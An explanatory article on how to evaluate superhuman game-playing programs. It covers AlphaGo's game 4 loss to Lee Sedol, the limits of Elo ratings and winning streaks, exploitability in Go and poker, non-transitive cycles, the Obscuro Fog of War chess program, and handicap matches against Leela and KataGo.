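# How to evaluate a game-playing program that no opponent can beat

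## AlphaGo and the question it left open

DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company owned by Google, built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In October 2015, AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a holder of 18 international titles, by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, by three games to none, after which DeepMind retired it from competition.

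Go and chess programs at this level are called superhuman, meaning that they are stronger than the best human players in ordinary even games. A superhuman program is not necessarily perfect or unbeatable, and may still misplay whole families of positions. People usually find such weaknesses by studying the games a program loses, which they can't do once nobody can beat it. AlphaGo is a good first case because it lost exactly one public game to a top professional, and people who were there recorded what it computed while it was losing.

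### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Black goes first, and a stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. Connected stones of one colour form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the whole group and removes it from the board.

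A player may not place a stone where it would have no liberty, unless the move captures something. Suppose a white group surrounds two separate empty points, which players call eyes. To capture the group, Black would have to fill both, but the first stone placed in either eye would have no liberty and capture nothing, so the move is illegal. A group with two eyes is therefore alive, meaning the opponent can't capture it. A group that can neither make two eyes nor connect to a living group is usually dead, even while its stones are still on the board, and the opponent doesn't need to spend moves removing it. Much of the fighting in Go is over groups whose status is undecided, and whether such a group survives may depend on a single liberty many moves later.

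The game ends when both players pass or one resigns. Under the Chinese rules that AlphaGo used, a player's score is the number of his stones on the board plus his territory, the empty points those stones surround. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives compensation points called komi. In the Lee Sedol match komi was 7.5, and the half point rules out draws. A win counts the same whatever the margin.

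### How AlphaGo chose a move

Every position in Go has a definite result under perfect play, whether or not anyone knows it. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo, write this result as v\*(s) for a position s and define it recursively. If the game is over, v\*(s) is the outcome, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Otherwise

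v\*(s) = max over legal moves a of −v\*(f(s, a)),

where f(s, a) is the position after move a, and the minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. This is the game-theoretic value of the position. A blunder is a move that worsens it for the player who makes it. A computer could in principle work out v\* by reasoning back from every possible ending, but a Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150, so nobody can do it for the whole game. AlphaGo works with estimates.

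AlphaGo's policy network is a learned function that takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's move, and it predicted correctly in 57% of positions outside the training data. The researchers then improved a copy of the network through self-play, in which it played against earlier versions of itself. Each update made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. Without any lookahead, this second network won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program.

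Self-play also supplied the training data for the value network, which takes a position and predicts who will win as a single number. When the team trained the network on complete human games, it memorised their results, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the errors were almost equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

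The value network thus learns to predict the outcome of games in which AlphaGo's own policy plays both sides. Silver and colleagues explain that the network's output approximates the expected result under that policy, which in turn serves as an estimate of v\*. More games from the same policy improve only the first of these approximations. If neither side ever finds a certain defence in self-play, the results will be the same as if the defence did not exist, and a value network that fits those results perfectly will misjudge positions where the defence would change the outcome.

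Tree search, the looking ahead through possible continuations, is there to correct such errors. AlphaGo runs many simulations from the position on the board. Each one walks down the tree of continuations, and at every step it takes the move with the largest sum Q(s, a) + u(s, a). Q is the average evaluation from earlier simulations that went through that move. The bonus u is proportional to

P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)),

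where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N counts the visits it has had so far. Moves that look likely get attention early. As visits pile up the bonus shrinks, and after that only good results keep the search coming back. At the end of each walk AlphaGo evaluates the new position with the value network and also with a rollout, a very fast game to the finish between two crude players, and in its strongest setting gives the two equal weight. The result then updates the averages along the path. When time runs out AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

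This kind of search converges on perfect play if given unlimited simulations, but it may not come close in a few minutes. One possible reason is that it may hardly look at a move to which the policy network gives a very low probability. Under the formula, a move with a probability of one in ten thousand starts with a bonus ten thousand times smaller than a near-certain move's.

### The match in Seoul

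*AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) is a log of the match, kept on Google's blog. The five games ran from 9 to 15 March 2016. They were played without handicap, and each player had two hours followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds. AlphaGo won the first three games. DeepMind had little reason to expect a different result, because in its own tests the 2015 version had won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs.

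In game 4 Lee played White. He planned to take territory early, let AlphaGo build a large, loose framework, and invade it late. According to *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016), Lee had been trying this since game 2 without success. AlphaGo had a good position for the first half of the game. At move 78 Lee wedged a stone into the centre, AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79, and it resigned after 180 moves.

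Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, was posting on Twitter as this happened. In his first message, which 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo [Video]* quotes, he wrote that AlphaGo was doing well and then got confused on move 87. In a later post, which Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* (2016) reproduces, he wrote that the mistake was on move 79 and that the program only came to realise it around move 87. He explained in a further post, reported by NPR (2016), that by "thought" and "realisation" he meant only the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87".

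AlphaGo had Black in that game and so played the odd-numbered moves. According to Hassabis, it made the losing move and then played moves 81, 83 and 85 before its estimate of its winning chances clearly fell. He gave no figures for the moves in between, so the estimate may have begun to fall a little earlier. Anyone who dated the error by the fall in the estimate would have placed it eight moves too late, as Hassabis did at first.

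Move 78 may not have been a winning move. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who commented on the match in English, called it brilliant on the day. Garlock reports that by the next morning Redmond had gone through the variations and was convinced that it did not work. One reply in apetresc's *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), a forum thread from the day of the game, mentions that two other commentators could not make the wedge succeed against correct answers either. If they were right, Lee's move left the game-theoretic value unchanged, in Black's favour, and the blunder was entirely AlphaGo's. The game would then be evidence that AlphaGo missed a correct reply, not that it met a stronger plan. This is expert analysis rather than proof, since nobody has computed v\* for the position.

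Google wrote after the match that move 78, the wedge, had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. That figure presumably comes from a network trained to predict human moves. If so, the search would have barely examined the wedge before it was played. This would explain why AlphaGo was unprepared, but not why it answered wrongly, because the search for move 79 started with the wedge already on the board.

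### Holes of unknown number

beSUCCESS printed a statement that David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, made after the game. Because the program learns for itself and improves by self-play, he said, it is hard to say when and where holes in its knowledge will occur. DeepMind had come to Seoul because "it’s hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone", and it needed a creative opponent. According to NPR, the programmers told reporters that they were not good enough at Go to test AlphaGo's weaknesses themselves.

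Three months later Aja Huang, one of the program's main developers, gave a talk at Leiden University. Notes on the talk are in a 2016 forum thread started by wineandgolover, *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*. Huang's slide on game 4 suggested two causes, each with a question mark. One was the horizon effect, meaning the refutation lay too deep in the tree for the search to reach. The other was a weakness of the value network, which had trained on too few similar positions. According to the slide, the latest version no longer had the problem. Someone in the audience then asked how many more holes like the one in game 4 were in AlphaGo's network, but the notes record no answer.

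Huang's two suggestions correspond to two things an evaluator looks for, biases and limits. A *bias* is a systematic error that recurs across a recognisable class of positions. If the value network overrates large central frameworks whenever the opponent has a certain kind of wedge, the same error should show up in other games with other stones around it. A *limit* is a boundary beyond which the program stops playing correctly, set by the kind of position or the amount of search. If AlphaGo finds the right reply to move 78 after ten minutes but misses it after one, the position lies past a limit of search effort. The two can occur together, since a biased estimate directs the search towards the wrong moves, and finding the correct one then takes more effort. One game is not enough to tell them apart. An evaluator needs to test related positions with several search budgets and have a way of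 telling which answers are right.

Lee concluded from the game that AlphaGo had two weaknesses: it was less comfortable with Black, and it handled unexpected moves badly (Janjevic, 2016, *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo*). Both are reasonable proposals about bias, but the match could not settle either. AlphaGo had already won game 2 with Black. Lee asked to take Black in game 5 to show that he could win with either colour, so AlphaGo did not play Black again in the match. Plenty of unexpected moves in the first three games had also done AlphaGo no harm.

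### Telling a strange move from a wrong one

People's surprise at a move is poor evidence that the move is a mistake, and game 2 is the standard example. At move 37 AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it down, on the fifth line from the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising machine behaviour, includes Silver's memory of the moment. Players learn from childhood that a shoulder hit belongs on the third or fourth line, and some of those watching thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had put this one in the wrong place. According to Marc Lanctot, a researcher in DeepMind's London office, the colleague narrating the game there stopped talking, and the people in the room spent the next hour or two unsure how things would turn out.

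The evidence all suggests that move 37 was sound, and nobody has refuted it. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and Silver says that professionals now treat the idea as ordinary knowledge. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) notes that a later program, KataGo, chose the same point after one preparatory exchange when it analysed the position. None of this is proof, because winning a game doesn't show that each move in it was sound, and two programs that both learned from self-play might make the same mistake.

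Google estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, the same as for Lee's move 78. That figure measures only how unfamiliar a move is. The case against AlphaGo's move 79 rests on other evidence: strong players found a better reply to move 78, AlphaGo's position fell apart within a few moves, and its own estimate reversed once the consequences were close enough for it to detect. Move 37 apparently left v\* unchanged, while move 79 apparently changed it from a win to a loss.

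Game 5 is harder to classify. At moves 58 and 59 AlphaGo made an exchange after which a group of its stones died. Redmond thought the trouble had begun at move 48, with an error like the one in game 4. In *Game 5*, a commentary that DeepMind published, Fan (2016) checked the program's data and found that its win estimate had barely moved. Fan Hui was the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten in October 2015. He judged the exchange foolish for anyone seeking the best move, but thought that AlphaGo was not behind overall and that the dead stones kept some use. The estimate passed 70% by move 68 and 92% by move 144, and AlphaGo won.

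The steady estimate does not show that the exchange was harmless, because the value network's estimate also held steady in game 4 immediately after the losing move. The later rise in the game with the exchange is weak evidence too, because Fan thought that Lee had made a serious mistake in the meantime, at move 79. The exchange could still have been harmless, since AlphaGo's training rewarded winning and ignored the margin, so giving up stones in a won position need not be a blunder. Deciding whether White threw something away at move 58 would take analysis that does not depend on AlphaGo's evaluations.

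### The end of human opposition

After the last game in Seoul, Lee said that AlphaGo was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans" (reported in Janjevic, 2016). That was true for less than a year. In January 2017 a new version, AlphaGo Master, played leading professionals online and won all 60 games. In May it played Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China, in a series that Hong Kong Free Press (2017) described as a closely watched measure of progress in artificial intelligence. Ke lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and resigned the other two. On the day of the third game, Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that the event had been AlphaGo's last. They released 50 games that the program had played against itself and promised a tool that would show its analysis of positions. Players could still study AlphaGo, but they could no longer look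 for its weaknesses by playing against it.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone, starting with random moves. They tested it against earlier versions of AlphaGo instead of human players. It uses one network for both moves and values, and no rollouts. During training, the search chooses the moves, and the network learns to match those choices and predict the winner, which gives the next round of search better guesses to start from. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the conditions of the Seoul match. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

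The same paper reports that AlphaGo Zero worked out most of the concepts of Go from scratch, including corner openings that professionals had not known. Yet it learned ladders late, though these long zigzag capturing sequences are taught to human beginners in their first lessons. Silver and colleagues call this surprising. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a program that excels at difficult things has mastered the easy ones, or guess where its gaps are from what people find hard.

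AlphaGo Zero lost eleven games to Master, and somebody could study them for errors. But Master used the same algorithm and network design, with human data and hand-made features added. If two such programs share a weakness, neither will steer the other toward positions that expose it, and if one makes a mistake in such a position anyway, the other may fail to punish it. Lee had learned Go differently, and in game 4 he led AlphaGo into a position that its self-play had apparently explored little.

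That one loss gave DeepMind a specific position, the wrong move AlphaGo played there, and a record of its estimated chance of winning, which stayed at about 70% after the game had turned. AlphaGo won all 63 of its games in 2017, so they provided no similar evidence, but a perfect score is weaker evidence of perfect play than it seems. The evaluator of such a program has to find its biases and limits without an opponent who can expose its mistakes by winning. A correct answer exists for every position, but the evaluator usually cannot compute it.

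## What a winning record can and cannot show

An evaluator who has a long run of wins and no stronger opponent must first decide what to measure, because "How good is the program?" can refer to three quantities. *Strength* is the program's score against some population of opponents. *Distance from perfect play* is how often and how badly it blunders, whether or not the opponent notices. *Exploitability* is how far its score falls below the game-theoretic value against the opponent best suited to beat it. A match record measures strength directly but is only loosely related to the other two.

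A program that plays perfectly could easily win fewer games against people than one that occasionally blunders. In a lost position, every legal move leaves the game-theoretic value unchanged, so no move counts as a blunder and a program can defend feebly while still playing perfectly. A program that sets its opponents hard problems in lost positions could win more games that way than it loses through blunders elsewhere.

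### Sixty wins as a rating

Chess and Go players usually express strength as an Elo rating, after Arpad Elo, who devised the system for chess. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the formula. If players i and j have ratings r_i and r_j, then i's expected score against j is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(r_i − r_j)/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a loss 0 (and a draw, where the game allows one, a half). Only the difference between the ratings matters. Equal players expect 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 10/11, or about 0.91. After each game a player's rating moves by the actual score minus the expected score, times a constant that is often 16 or 32. With a constant of 32, a player who is 200 points ahead gains about 8 points for a win and drops 24 for a loss.

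The formula also runs backwards, from a score to a rating gap:

r_i − r_j = 400 · log₁₀(E / (1 − E)).

AlphaGo Zero's 89 wins and 11 losses against AlphaGo Master, for example, correspond to a gap of about 363 points. A perfect score (E = 1) would imply an infinite gap, so Master's 60 wins in 60 games against professionals have to be analyzed another way.

Suppose Master had the same chance q of losing each game, independently of the others. The chance of 60 straight wins is then (1 − q)^60, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.049. A higher loss rate would have produced the record less than one time in twenty, so with 95% confidence the loss rate is below about 5%. (For a run of n straight wins, this bound is approximately 3/n.) An expected score of 0.951 corresponds to a gap of roughly 515 Elo points, so Master was at least about 500 points stronger than its opponents.

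Sixty straight wins put no upper bound on a program's advantage over its opponents. A program with a true loss rate of 1%, which is about 800 rating points ahead, would win 60 in a row 55% of the time. One that loses a game in a thousand is about 1,200 points ahead and would do it 94% of the time. The record is consistent with both, and with a program that never loses. Longer runs raise the lower bound slowly. 300 straight wins are evidence of a loss rate below 1%, and demonstrating each further 400 points of advantage takes about ten times as many games.

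The bound also holds only for opponents like those already met. The rate q is an average over a pool of professionals playing as they usually do. If one player in a thousand knew a sequence that always beat the program, a random sample of 60 opponents from the pool would include no such player 94% of the time. Once the sequence became public, the loss rate could rise from nearly zero to nearly one without any change in the program. A different time limit can also change the rate.

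Ratings don't show what kind of mistakes a program makes, because the calculation uses only results. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) points out that Elo includes no information about the task itself. A program that misplays one kind of position can therefore have the same rating as one that errs slightly everywhere.

### Best responses and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, set out the standard definitions for such games. A strategy π is a complete rule for choosing moves, possibly with some randomness. Write u(π, σ) for the average result of a player who uses π against an opponent who uses σ. In Go this runs from +1, if π always wins, to −1, if it always loses. The value of the game is

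v\* = max over π of min over σ of u(π, σ),

which is the best average result a player can guarantee against every possible opponent. A best response to π is a strategy b(π) that makes u(π, σ) as low as possible. The exploitability of π is the shortfall

δ(π) = v\* − u(π, b(π)).

A program has to play both sides, so researchers average δ over the two. The values for the two sides add up to zero, which leaves only the best responder's average result. Exploitability therefore has a definite meaning in Go, even though nobody knows which colour wins under perfect play. Nobody can compute a best response to a full-strength Go program either, but if an opponent beats the program on average over both colours, the opponent's average result is a lower bound on exploitability, because a best response must do at least as well.

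In rock-paper-scissors, with a win counting 1, a draw 0 and a loss -1, the value of the game is 0. If 95% of a population always chooses scissors and the rest always choose paper, a player who always chooses rock wins 95% of the time, which gives a rating about 500 points above the field. But anyone who chooses paper beats this player every game, so the player's exploitability is 1, the maximum. Someone who picks each option at random a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, but breaks even against everybody and so gets a middling rating.

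The same thing can happen in Go. Consider a player that is perfect except that, after one particular sequence of ten moves by the opponent, it blunders away a won game. Suppose that ordinary opponents always make a mistake somewhere, and that they stumble on the fatal sequence once in 10,000 games. The player's rating is then 1,600 points above theirs, and its chance of winning 60 games in a row is better than 99%. It is also almost perfect by any count of blunders. But its replies are fixed, so an opponent who knows the sequence can force it every time. With the other colour, which loses under perfect play, the player has no defence against a perfect opponent anyway. Its exploitability is therefore 1, the same as that of a player who resigns on the first move. Timbers and colleagues make this comparison for chess and conclude that exploitability alone doesn't fully measure how strong a player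 is.

### Perfect and hidden information

Go and chess are games of perfect information, in which both players see everything. Such games always have a perfect strategy that needs no randomness, and every position has a value of its own, so whether a move is a blunder doesn't depend on what the player would have done in other positions. But exploitability is a crude measure here. In Go, where komi rules out draws, a program that always gives the same reply in the same position has an exploitability of either 0 or 1, and presumably every existing program scores 1. Timbers and colleagues propose a finer measure based on how hard it is to learn to exploit the program, for instance how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win.

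Poker players hide their cards, but one who bets big only with good cards reveals their strength, so good play involves bluffing at random with the right frequency. An evaluator cannot judge a bet from one hand, because whether it is correct depends on what the same player would have done with other cards. Exploitability is measured in chips lost per hand, and it is zero only when neither side's strategy leaves anything to exploit, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. In poker, exploitability therefore also measures distance from perfect play. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for this reason, and warns that tests against a fixed set of opponents can reward brittle programs that exploit those opponents' particular flaws.

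Poker researchers have measured how far a program's exploitability can depart from its match results. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) studied programs from an annual competition in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The game has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many to compute an exact best response, so they used a simple attacker that could query the program's strategy. The attacker uses the program's bets to calculate the probability of each hand the program might hold, then picks the action that would be best if nobody bet again. It plays by the ordinary rules, so its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

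In the 2016 competition, the winning margin in each match among the top three programs was less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Lisý and Bowling could test the second- and third-placed programs, along with two older entrants, and found that each of the four was exploitable for more than 3,180 thousandths per hand. A player who folds every hand loses only 750. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in direct play, but the attacker used in the tests won more from Slumbot than from Act1. The attacker's winnings are only lower bounds on exploitability, so they do not prove that Slumbot was the more exploitable program.

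A failed attack is weak evidence that a program is safe. When Lisý and Bowling limited their attacker to four betting options, it lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand to one program, although an exact best response with the same options would have won 90. When the attacker could choose from 56 bet sizes and used them only in the last two betting rounds, it won about 2,400.

A near-perfect opponent can also fail to exploit most of a player's weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues trained a player at Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game, and matched it against one that was extremely close to equilibrium. The near-equilibrium player won, but only about 30% as much as a best response would have. The trained player was slightly more exploitable than one that moves at random. An equilibrium strategy limits losses against every opponent but is not tailored to exploit any particular one,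 just as a random rock-paper-scissors player breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

### Cycles of strength

A single number per player makes sense only if strength is *transitive*, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. In a cycle, C beats A instead. Earlier researchers had noticed a cycle among Go programs. It involved Zen, an independent program, and two versions of AlphaGo, one relying on the value network and the other on the policy network. Balduzzi and colleagues used DeepMind's published results to test how well Elo handles this cycle.

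| Match | Share won by the first-named | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value-network version v policy-network version | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Policy-network version v Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Zen v value-network version | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Ratings fitted to these three programs and five other versions of AlphaGo pick the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. More data would not have helped. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings can reproduce a set of winning chances only if, for every three players i, j and k,

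log(p_ij / p_ji) + log(p_jk / p_kj) + log(p_ki / p_ik) = 0,

where p_ij is the chance that i beats j. In a cycle every term is positive, so the sum cannot be zero. Their extension of Elo gives each player extra coordinates besides the rating, and it predicted the right winner in all three matches.

Cycles also make a player's rating depend on who else is in the pool. If rock, paper and scissors each play the others equally often, all three get the same rating. If a second copy of scissors is added, rock gets the highest rating because it now wins two of its three matches. Balduzzi and colleagues propose a method called Nash averaging, which weights the players by an equilibrium of a game played on the table of results, so that extra copies make no difference. Extra copies can still change the ratings in their multidimensional version of Elo, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice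 Theory* (2023).

Elo can rank players wrongly even where there are no cycles. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows this with three players. Suppose the first player beats each of the others 55% of the time, and the second beats the third 99% of the time. The first averages 55% and the second averages 72%, so Elo ranks the second higher, even though it loses to the first more often than it wins. A program can thus get a high rating by beating weak opponents very reliably, and a rating list may hide that a lower-rated program beats it.

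*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) is partly reassuring on this point for someone evaluating a superhuman program. It suggests that the strategies of a typical game form the shape of a spinning top, where height is general strength and width is the amount of cycling at that strength. In this picture, cycles are common among middling players and rare among the strongest.

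As part of their case, Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Each player in the proof encodes an identity number in its early moves by placing stones in a pattern on its own half of the board. It reads the opponent's number in the same way and looks up the pair in a fixed table that lists who is to win. The player listed as the loser then loses on purpose, for instance by resigning. The table can hold any pattern of results, including an enormous cycle. Nobody would play like this, and Czarnecki and colleagues place these strategies in the wide middle of the spinning top.

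For evidence about more sensible players, *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) samples players from nine games. For most of these, it uses about 1,000 players built from two standard search algorithms with different search depths and random seeds, including some that try to lose. It sorts the players into layers by finding an equilibrium among them, removing the players in it, and repeating the process on the rest. A large layer means a lot of cycling. The layers were largest at middling strength and shrank towards both ends. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports a similar pattern in a billion games between people, with cycling greatest around the ratings where most players are and fading among the strongest.

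These results are weak evidence about opponents trained only to beat one program at Go or chess, because the chess games were between people and the Go sample came from standard search algorithms on a 3-by-3 board. On the full board, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs that lose to amateurs but beat KataGo, which is stronger than human professionals. So a superhuman program can be part of a cycle that includes a bad player: the trained program beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the trained program. The spinning top may still describe fairly well how strong players do against each other, but it doesn't guarantee that any one of them would hold up against an opponent trained to beat it.

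### Ratings earned against earlier versions

Balduzzi and colleagues observe that programs trained by self-play far beyond the human level can only really be evaluated against each other. Developers usually match each new version against the older ones and add up the gains.

If each version scores 75% against the one before it, each gains about 191 Elo points. After ten such gains, the latest version should be about 1,900 points above the original and lose to it about once in 60,000 games. But this assumes that the gains add up. If each version has learned mainly to beat its predecessor, the series may be going in a circle, as in the sequence rock, paper, scissors, rock, where each move always beats the one before it but there is no overall improvement. A direct match between the newest and oldest versions would reveal this and is easy to run.

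Czarnecki and colleagues ran learning experiments that show when such cycles arise. They started with a small group of weak players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with a player that beat the group on average. Small groups went round in cycles in every game except a perfectly transitive one. In most of the real games, groups above a certain size reached the strongest players available. A program that has faced a wide range of past versions is therefore less likely to have only appeared to improve.

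Even a wide range of related programs can share a weakness, as AlphaGo Zero and Master may have, and their ratings will rise despite it. Adding an unrelated program to the pool, even a much weaker one, tests for shared weaknesses in a way that adding another hundred old versions would not.

Large rating gaps also imply winning rates that probably nobody has checked. DeepMind's published ratings put a successor program 1,446 points above the AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol. In slides for a talk on their work, Wang and colleagues convert that gap to a winning rate of about 99.97%, or one loss in several thousand games. Taken by itself, AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 result against the same AlphaGo supports a gap of only about 600 points.

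### The case of Obscuro

Claims of superhuman play still rest mainly on matches. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, a program that plays Fog of War chess. In this variant, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the enemy king. There is no check, so a player can lose the king to a piece they never saw.

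Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program. It won 97 games and lost 3 against people rated from 1450 to 2006 on chess.com. It then beat the top-ranked player on the site's fast-game list, who was rated 2318, by 16 games to 4. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds a move.

Zhang and Sandholm excluded 17 of the original 117 games, leaving 100, for reasons such as disconnections, early departures and opponents who were clearly losing on purpose. Even if Obscuro had lost all 17, it would have scored 83%, so the exclusions don't change the conclusion that it is much stronger than players of that level.

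The claim that Obscuro is "superhuman" rests mainly on its match against the top-ranked player. Its 16–4 score corresponds to a lead of 241 rating points, and two equal players would produce a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, only 1.2% of the time. But twenty games give only a rough estimate of the lead. An exact 95% interval for the winning rate runs from about 56% to 94%, which corresponds to a lead of about 45 to 485 points. The match is good evidence that Obscuro was stronger than this one player at this speed. Extending that conclusion to people in general assumes that the ranking list put the best player first and that this player's style doesn't happen to suit Obscuro.

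Obscuro's seven losses to humans are harder to interpret than a loss at Go would be. In Go, a program that loses from a theoretically won position must have blundered. In Fog of War chess, a player has to randomize its moves, because an opponent who could predict them would in effect see the whole board while the player saw only part of it. Any randomized strategy will sometimes meet a reply that beats the move it chose. Zhang and Sandholm point out that Obscuro has a small chance of losing its king in the first few moves to a queen check it cannot see, and that optimal play may well include such losses. Even a perfect player would occasionally lose to one that moves at random, although Obscuro won all 1,000 of its test games against such an opponent.

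None of the matches measured exploitability. Zhang and Sandholm checked how close Obscuro's strategy came to equilibrium and found a typical gap worth about half a pawn, but only inside the part of the game that its search had built. The search discards some positions on the assumption that they don't matter, and they acknowledge that this has no worst-case guarantee. One of their experiments leaves open the possibility that a change that helps the program win more games also makes it more exploitable. Obscuro limits its randomness, choosing among at most three moves and often playing just one, and this version scored 70.2% in 1,000 games against a version that mixed more freely. Less randomness may remove bad moves that an unfinished calculation had let in. It may also make the program easier to predict for someone who has studied it, which a match against a copy that hasn't studied it would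 not reveal. The top human player had one night to study the program, between the two days of the match, with ten games to work from.

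## Handicap games as a measure of strength

When one side wins every game, the record gives only a lower bound on the gap between the players. To estimate the gap, the evaluator can give the weaker side an advantage at the start, called a handicap, and increase it until the two sides score about equally. The size of that handicap is then the measure of the gap, in stones or points in Go, or in pieces in chess.

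The Elo formula shows how much this helps. If a player scores E on average over n games without draws, the standard error of the estimated rating gap is about

174 / √(n · E(1 − E)).

The standard error of the estimated Elo difference is 35 points after 100 games with an even score. After 100 games with a score of 99%, it is 175 points, and reducing it to 35 would take about 25 times as many games.

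### Choosing the conditions

In handicap Go, the weaker player takes Black and places two or more stones before White's first move. In chess, the stronger player starts without a knight, a rook or the queen. The gaps between these handicaps are large, but organisers can make finer adjustments by changing who moves first. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program built on AlphaGo Zero's methods, run versions that give piece odds on the website Lichess. When they added one that gives a rook, they expected it to perform at about 2650 on the site's rating scale with White and 2500 with Black, according to *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*.

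The size of a handicap has to be measured. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* argues that the piece values beginners learn, three pawns for a knight, five for a rook and nine for a queen, are endgame values. Counting the loss of the f-pawn as 1, it estimates a missing knight at 3, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. In *Table*, the Go player antti used KataGo to convert handicap stones into points. At nine stones, KataGo put White 110.7 points behind. When antti gave White 110 points of komi, which should have made the game almost even, KataGo still rated White as worse off. A program's estimate of the deficit is thus a poor measure of a large handicap, so antti instead looked for the komi at which KataGo rated each setting as even.

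The result of a handicap game depends on time limits and hardware as well as the pieces removed. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played eight slow games against Leela at knight odds, winning two, losing one and drawing five. After the first three games, the Leela team raised the program's search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 visits a move, and Leela had a winning score in the remaining five. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the odds program, wrote that this could be a coincidence, in posts included in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). He also noted that Leela struggled without its queenside knight but scored evenly without its kingside one. Eight games are too few to establish either effect, but "knight odds" covers a range of tests that differ in search limit and in which knight is removed.

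People also need a reason to try hard. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), a forum thread, Kaufman says his prize events use fast games because few titled players will play long ones for a modest prize, and because longer games make it easier to cheat with a computer undetected. An evaluator who wants slow games therefore needs either supervision or a lot of money.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

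In Seoul in July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, took a two-stone handicap in three games against KataGo. He was paid 50 million won (about $35,000) for each game and another 50 million for each win. He had five hours a game plus one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to Segye Ilbo's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, as Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports.

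Shin chose the handicap himself. He said that people cannot beat such a program in an even game, but that three stones would probably make him the favourite. At the start, computer analysis gave him a 99% chance of winning and a lead of about 18 points. He planned to avoid fighting and protect the lead.

Shin lost the first game. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that KataGo's second move was an approach that people rarely play. Shin thought it might have lost KataGo about a point, but it made his month of preparation useless. The estimate of Shin's chance of winning stayed at 99% until about move 70, but KataGo was ahead by about move 102. Shin resigned after 245 moves, when the analysis put him 28.8 points behind. The 99% estimate applied to a player as strong as the program, so it did not mean that Shin would win from there 99 times in 100.

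In the second game, Shin steered into a long standard corner sequence he knew by heart. After 53 moves it had settled about a quarter of the board, leaving KataGo less room to complicate the game, and he won by 4.5 points. In the third, he played for territory and won by 11.5 points, and his estimated chance of winning stayed at 95% or higher throughout. The Korea Times reports that he said afterwards he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently at two stones.

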